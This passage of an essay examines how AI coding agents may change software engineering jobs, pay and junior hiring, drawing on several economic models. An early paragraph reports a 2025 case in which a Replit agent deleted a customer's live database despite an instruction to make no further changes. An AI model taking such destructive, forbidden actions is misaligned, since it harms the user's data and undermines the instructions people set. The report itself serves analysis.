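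Employers decide what agents are permitted to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This might be because the agents have poor judgment. It might equally be because OpenAI wants a person to answer for these decisions, a reason that would hold even if its agents chose well.

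Responsibility matters more in operations than in coding because mistakes affect customers immediately. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The model failed by ignoring the instruction, but its access to the live database was a design choice. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a restriction that would also apply to a more careful model.

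Cost is another reason, unrelated to competence. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A laboratory may consider that good value, but a shop that wants an agent to monitor its payment reminders overnight would compare the agent's price with that of an alarm that alerts someone by phone.

These reasons change in different ways. Better models reduce inability, while changing the settings can fix an access problem in an afternoon. Permission depends on contracts, insurance, regulators and the outcome of the last accident, so it may lag behind ability for years or change in one meeting. Firms that bought Copilot have kept hiring infrastructure engineers steadily, which could be for any of these reasons.

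A company could run an agent alongside its staff to find out whether it still needs engineers on duty because the agent is less able or because someone has to be responsible. Each time an alarm goes off, the agent gets the same measurements as the engineer on duty and writes down the repair it would make, but can't carry it out. Engineers then judge both repairs without knowing whose is whose. If the agent's repairs are worse, the obstacle is ability. If they are as good and the company still won't let the agent act, the engineer is there because someone has to be responsible, and the company would have to decide how many engineers that takes.

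## What automating part of the job does to the rest

A company that uses AI for coding could end up with far fewer engineers, or with more, even if AI never becomes good at system design or operations. The number depends on how much of its engineers' time coding used to take, how much more software people want once it gets cheaper, and whether the company can separate coding from the rest of the job.

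### How much faster the whole job gets

Suppose AI speeds up a share s of an engineer's work by a factor of k, and everything else takes as long as before. Her output per hour then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

The part in the outer brackets is how long an hour's work now takes. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only part of its work.

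If an engineer does 30 percent of her work ten times faster, work that used to take an hour takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 hours, so she gets 1.37 times as much done. A tool that did the same 30 percent instantly would raise the figure only to 1.43. Doing another 30 percent of her work ten times faster helps much more, because the same work then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 hours and she gets 2.17 times as much done as at the start.

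Each step saves her 0.27 hours, but the first raises her output by 37 percent and the second raises it by another 59 percent, because the job is already shorter by then. If AI takes over cloud work after coding, automating cloud work could therefore affect the number of engineers more than automating coding.

The gain from speeding up coding depends heavily on coding's share of the work week, which estimates put anywhere from about 11 percent to more than 60 percent. At 11 percent, making coding ten times faster raises output per hour by only 11 percent.

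The formula also leaves out the time engineers spend checking AI's work. Suppose each check takes 0.05 hours. If an engineer checks AI's code and then its cloud configuration, an hour's work takes 0.56 hours. If AI does both steps in a row and she checks only the result, it takes 0.51 hours.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighboring steps as one chain. In the model, a firm can benefit from giving AI a step that a person would do better, because keeping a person in the middle would break the chain. Software engineers may therefore lose some steps to AI even where they are better at them.

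### Whether cheaper software means fewer engineers

Faster work doesn't by itself tell us how many engineers a firm needs. Raymond and Dillon split the change in a role's working hours into three parts:

d ln L = d ln Q + Σ φ × d ln a − Σ φ × d ln θ

Here "d ln" means a small percentage change, and Σ sums over the tasks in the role. L is the hours the firm needs from the role, and Q is how much software the firm produces. For each task, φ is the fraction of the role's hours that go to it, a is the share of the task that the role handles, and θ is how much of the task the role completes per hour. Raymond and Dillon call the three parts scale, reallocation and productivity.

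Suppose a company's software engineers spend half their time coding, and AI makes them 10 percent faster at it. They also take over some cloud setup from the infrastructure engineers. The two groups used to split that work equally, but the software engineers now do 55 percent of it. Cloud setup takes up 20 percent of the software engineers' hours and 40 percent of the infrastructure engineers'. Lower costs let the company produce 4 percent more software.

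| Change in hours needed (%) | Software engineers | Infrastructure engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | +4 | +4 |
| Reallocation | +2 | −4 |
| Productivity | −5 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | 0 |

This company's next software engineering job ad would probably ask for more cloud skills, even though each program needs no more cloud work than before. The three parts can't be separated using job postings, and Raymond and Dillon measured only their sum. Firms that bought Copilot because of a contract review hired less afterward, so within a year the extra software they produced did not create enough work to replace the hours they saved.

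The size of the scale effect depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the hours needed for a unit of software and its price both fall by 30 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 0.7^(−0.5) = 1.20 times as much. Each unit takes 0.7 times as many hours, so employment falls by 16 percent, to 0.7 × 1.20 = 0.84 of its old level. If the elasticity is 2, customers buy 2.04 times as much, and employment rises by 43 percent.

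| Fall in hours per unit | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −16% | 0 | +43% |
| 54% (60 percent of the work done ten times faster) | −32% | 0 | +117% |

A stronger tool makes the effect larger in both directions, so we can't tell which column is right from AI's improvement alone. Imas gives an extreme case in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in which ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more than before, the firm needs only one worker.

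Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity of demand for software. Prices may not fall with costs, because a firm with few competitors can keep the savings as profit. Elasticity can also look higher for one firm than for the industry, since the first firm to cut its prices takes customers from its rivals until they have the same tools. Software that a company writes for its own staff has no price, so demand for it depends on how many jobs nobody requested because they would have taken too long, like the finance manager's payment reminders. Most companies have a backlog of such jobs, which is a reason to expect a high elasticity at first and a lower one once engineers have worked through it.

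### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes production in which one bad step ruins the whole product. It is named after the rubber seal that failed in the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies the theory to jobs in which AI takes over some of the tasks. Software fits the theory fairly well, because a well-written reminder program is useless if its database is misconfigured.

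In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker's output is the qualities of her tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours she spends on it. Suppose an engineer divides eight hours equally among design, coding, cloud setup and operations, and two hours on a task produce a quality of 1. Her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the coding at the same quality, she can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three tasks. Their quality rises to 1.33 and her output to 1.33³ = 2.37. They call this the focus mechanism. In this example, her output would rise even if the AI's code were only half as good as hers.

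The same equation shows when her advantage ends. The table excludes the cost of the machines and places no limit on how many of the four tasks the firm can automate.

| Quality of AI on each task | Best output with the engineer | Output of AI alone | What the engineer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's contribution grows as AI improves, then drops to zero when AI reaches a quality of 4, the quality she can achieve by spending all eight hours on one task. Because the firm also has to pay her wage, it would let her go somewhat before that point. Gans acknowledges in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict when full automation is a credible option.

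Imas adds a reason for firms to automate a job's last tasks quickly. If a $10 million tool takes over one of a job's twenty tasks, the firm still has to employ someone for the other nineteen. If it takes over the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader of the essay concluded that workers in partly automated jobs should expect their value to keep rising until they lose the job almost overnight. A rising wage for engineers with design skills would therefore be poor evidence that their jobs are safe.

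The model's weak point is the link between hours and quality. Spending three times as long setting up the database for the payment reminders won't make it three times better, and once it works correctly, more attention adds nothing. The company then just doesn't have to pay for the hours that AI frees up. Design probably benefits more from extra time, since an engineer can consider more alternatives and ask the finance manager more questions. The focus mechanism is therefore a better argument for the value of design skills than of cloud skills.

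### Whether AI takes the expert part or the routine part

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that workers need enough expertise for the hardest task in their job, so automation changes who qualifies. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it, employment falls, and wages rise. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, employment rises, and wages fall.

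Their main example compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem solving, while inventory clerks lost their more specialized work, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
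| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To see whether the pattern is general, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of occupations from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as expert if its description used rare, field-specific words, and used software to match tasks that the two sources worded differently. Across 303 occupations, those that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers relative to the average, while those that lost expert tasks tended to do the reverse.

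The evidence is broad, but a lot else happened in those four decades. Online shopping, for example, must have created many of the stock clerks' jobs. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks could have fallen because customers did not want more bookkeeping. Their model rules out this explanation by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above 1.

Whether coding is the expert part of software work depends on the job. In the official figures, programmers, who mainly write code, earn about 30 percent less than software developers, which suggests that coding is the less expert part of a developer's job. If so, automating it with AI should raise developers' pay and reduce the number of people who qualify. For a finance manager who wants a small program, coding is the expert part, and AI removes that barrier. At the company that ordered its engineers to double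 their output, managers had the largest proportional gain.

### Whether firms can split the job

A job also survives if splitting its tasks between AI and a person costs too much. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a weak bundle, the firm can cheaply hand that task to AI and keep a person for the rest. The job narrows, and if demand for the product is inelastic enough, employment or pay falls. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks is too expensive, so AI helps the person, who still does the whole job.

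Garicano describes what makes a bundle strong in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

- Nobody can predict which task comes next. An alarm at night may mean a full disk or a flaw in the design, and an engineer who can handle only one of them has to pass on the other.
- Doing one task makes a person better at another. An engineer who has repaired the reminder program knows what to avoid in the next design.
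- Nobody can tell whose work caused a bad result. If AI drafts and a person signs, customers and regulators hold the person responsible.

All of these apply to software to some degree. DevOps spread partly because handing work between departments caused problems, which is evidence of a strong bundle. But most of the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied still employ separate infrastructure engineers. Pull requests, automated tests and configuration files also let one party do a piece of the work and another check it, which makes coding easy to hand to a machine. According to Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano himself thinks AI can already completely take over writing a function in a well-specified program.

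Garicano's two main cases show that a strong bundle protects an occupation only partly. Employment of travel agents has fallen more than 60 percent from its dot-com peak because customers could easily book flights themselves. The agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Accountants did better, although a 2013 study put their chance of automation at 94 percent. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow 5 percent by 2034, while it expects employment of bookkeeping clerks to fall 6 percent.

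Bookkeeping clerks are Garicano's example of a weak bundle and Autor and Thompson's example of a job that became more expert. Falling employment fits both theories, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The bundling theory also needs a way to measure a bundle's strength before AI arrives. Otherwise, its supporters can call any surviving job a strong bundle. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 talk in which Garicano said that we lack good research on which bundles will survive, and that the real threat to workers is cheaper coordination, which would let firms split jobs up.

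Firms can also change the tasks in a job without eliminating it. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling tasks can protect a senior job while the firm eliminates the less expert job that included the automated task. In software, for example, an architect would keep her job but get code from AI instead of from two junior engineers.

### What demand for design skills can mean

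None of these theories implies that the job is safe just because employers want design skills. If a team of ten engineers spends 30 percent of its time coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, 7.3 engineers can do the same work. Each of them spends more of the day on design, so the company's next job advertisement will stress design. But unless the company wants more software, it needs fewer engineers.

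Demand for these skills could have three explanations. Design could be a lasting complement to AI, becoming more valuable as code gets easier to produce. Employers could need people with design skills only until AI can do the work as well. Or employers could be asking for these skills out of a habit that predates AI, in which case the advertisements are weak evidence about AI's effects.

| If design skills are | Pay for them | Junior hiring | Team size |
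|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting complement | Rises and stays high | Falls, then recovers as firms need future designers | Smaller for each product; the total depends on demand |
| A temporary gap | Rises, then falls as AI improves | Falls and stays low | Keeps shrinking, perhaps suddenly |
| An older habit | No change due to AI | Follows the business cycle | No change due to AI |

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make the strongest case that human work will keep complementing AI. They divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses execution, but they argue that better models alone won't overcome the obstacles in deciding and delivering. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes their view that people remain the bottleneck in deciding what to build, in verifying the result and answering for it, and in understanding the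 code and the business well enough to do these things.

Answering for the result is the most convincing of these, because a company may want a person to be responsible however good its agents are. But this implies only that somebody keeps the job. One engineer could answer for the work of many agents, as Garicano expects in some fields. Understanding the code and the business looks more like an ability that AI could acquire if it had access to the same records and conversations.

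Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some level of ability. Willison (2026) reports that New York added a box about AI to its form for announcing large layoffs, and that none of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first full year ticked it. But companies have little reason to volunteer that information, and the form would not record a cut in hiring, which the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study made without dismissing more people.

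The temporary-gap explanation fits cloud skills better than design, because tests of AI on cloud work show no sign of a lasting barrier. Long-standing practice also explains much of the emphasis on work other than coding. The government's definition of a software engineer already included design in 2000, and in older time-use figures cited by Wladawsky-Berger, developers spent only 39 percent of their day writing, reading, debugging, testing and documenting code.

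Pay would be the best way to tell the older habit from the other two explanations, but the pay figures in postings come from a single month and don't separate the effect of design skills from that of seniority. No current data can distinguish a lasting complement from a temporary gap, because both predict rising pay and fewer junior jobs until AI catches up at design work or clearly fails to. Testing each new generation of models on design work would help most.

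### Who trains the next designers

Junior hiring also matters because today's senior engineers learned design while doing junior work. An engineer who wrote the function for the payment reminders, and was there when the alarm went off three months later, learned something about depending on other teams' data that she couldn't easily have learned from a book. If AI writes the function, nobody gets that experience. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman describe the incentive as "Hire seniors, automate juniors" and warn that it will leave the profession without experienced engineers.

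Each firm can act sensibly and still add to this shortage. Juniors can't afford to pay for their training, so they accept wages below the value of the routine work they do. Once AI does that work, they have less to offer in return for training. A firm that trains them anyway may lose them to a competitor that spent nothing on their training.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, estimates how much automating entry-level work could slow economic growth. In the model, novices learn by working alongside experts, and firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society because they ignore the effect on later generations. If AI automates 5 percent of entry-level tasks, annual growth in US output per person falls by about 0.05 percentage points in the long run. If it automates 30 percent, growth falls by 0.35 points, and output is about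 14 percent lower by 2100 than it would have been without AI, even after a one-time gain of 7 percent. Ide calls these rough calculations, not a forecast. They leave out new ideas that AI produces and assume that all the entry-level work teaches something.

One reply is that firms will start hiring juniors again when they run short of seniors. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model this. When the number of seniors is stable, the juniors who qualify each year exactly replace the seniors who leave, so

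juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who learn enough × share of juniors who stay)

If 20 percent of seniors leave each year, 12.5 percent of juniors learn enough to be promoted and 80 percent of juniors stay, a firm needs 0.2 ÷ (0.125 × 0.8) = 2 juniors per senior to replace the seniors who leave. The formula doesn't include productivity, so AI that only makes people faster leaves the ratio unchanged in the long run.

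Junior employment can fall much further in the short run than in the long run. Suppose a firm has 400 tasks a year, with 100 seniors who do two each and 200 juniors who do one each. If AI doubles the number of tasks each senior can do, the seniors can do all the work, and the firm employs no juniors that year. After a year, 20 seniors have left and the firm needs 80 juniors. The next year it needs 112, and it eventually settles at about 67 seniors and 133 juniors. The ratio is the same as before, but the firm employs 200 people instead of 300. Friebel and colleagues find that after larger shocks, hiring can swing between freezes and surges. They call the juniors who enter during a freeze a "lost cohort".

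If AI also helps juniors learn faster, the firm permanently needs fewer of them, because each one can replace a departing senior sooner. It is uncertain whether AI has this effect. Friebel and colleagues cite evidence that AI helps beginners catch up with experienced colleagues, but also a study in which students with unrestricted access to AI did worse once they lost it. Ide expects AI assistants to make up for some of the lost experience but also to weaken beginners' incentive to learn by doing.

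Garicano and Rayo reply in *Training in the Age of AI* that AI takes away the simplest work a trainee could do, but can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives firms more reason to train people. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains the test they derive, which divides what a fully trained person produces with AI by what AI produces alone. If the result is above e, about 2.72, training is sure to remain worthwhile. For example, if an experienced engineer with AI produces work worth $300,000 a year and AI alone produces $100,000 worth, the ratio is 3. If AI alone improves to $150,000 and the engineer with AI to $330,000, the ratio drops to 2.2, and training is no longer sure to remain worthwhile.

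The ratio will stay high only if AI alone remains much worse than AI working with an expert, so this reply holds only if human design skill continues to complement AI. The reply that firms will resume junior hiring also depends on this, because a firm that expects AI to design software within a few years has no reason to worry about running out of designers.

The proposed remedies include subsidies for training, taxes on automating entry-level work, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a time after they qualify. Rayo prefers better education, so that graduates start out able to do things AI can't. Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring beginners. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", for the same reason. A large company with low staff turnover can act on that advice because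 many of the people it trains will stay. A small shop that needs one engineer to maintain its payment reminders has much less reason to, and will probably keep advertising for someone who already knows how to design them.
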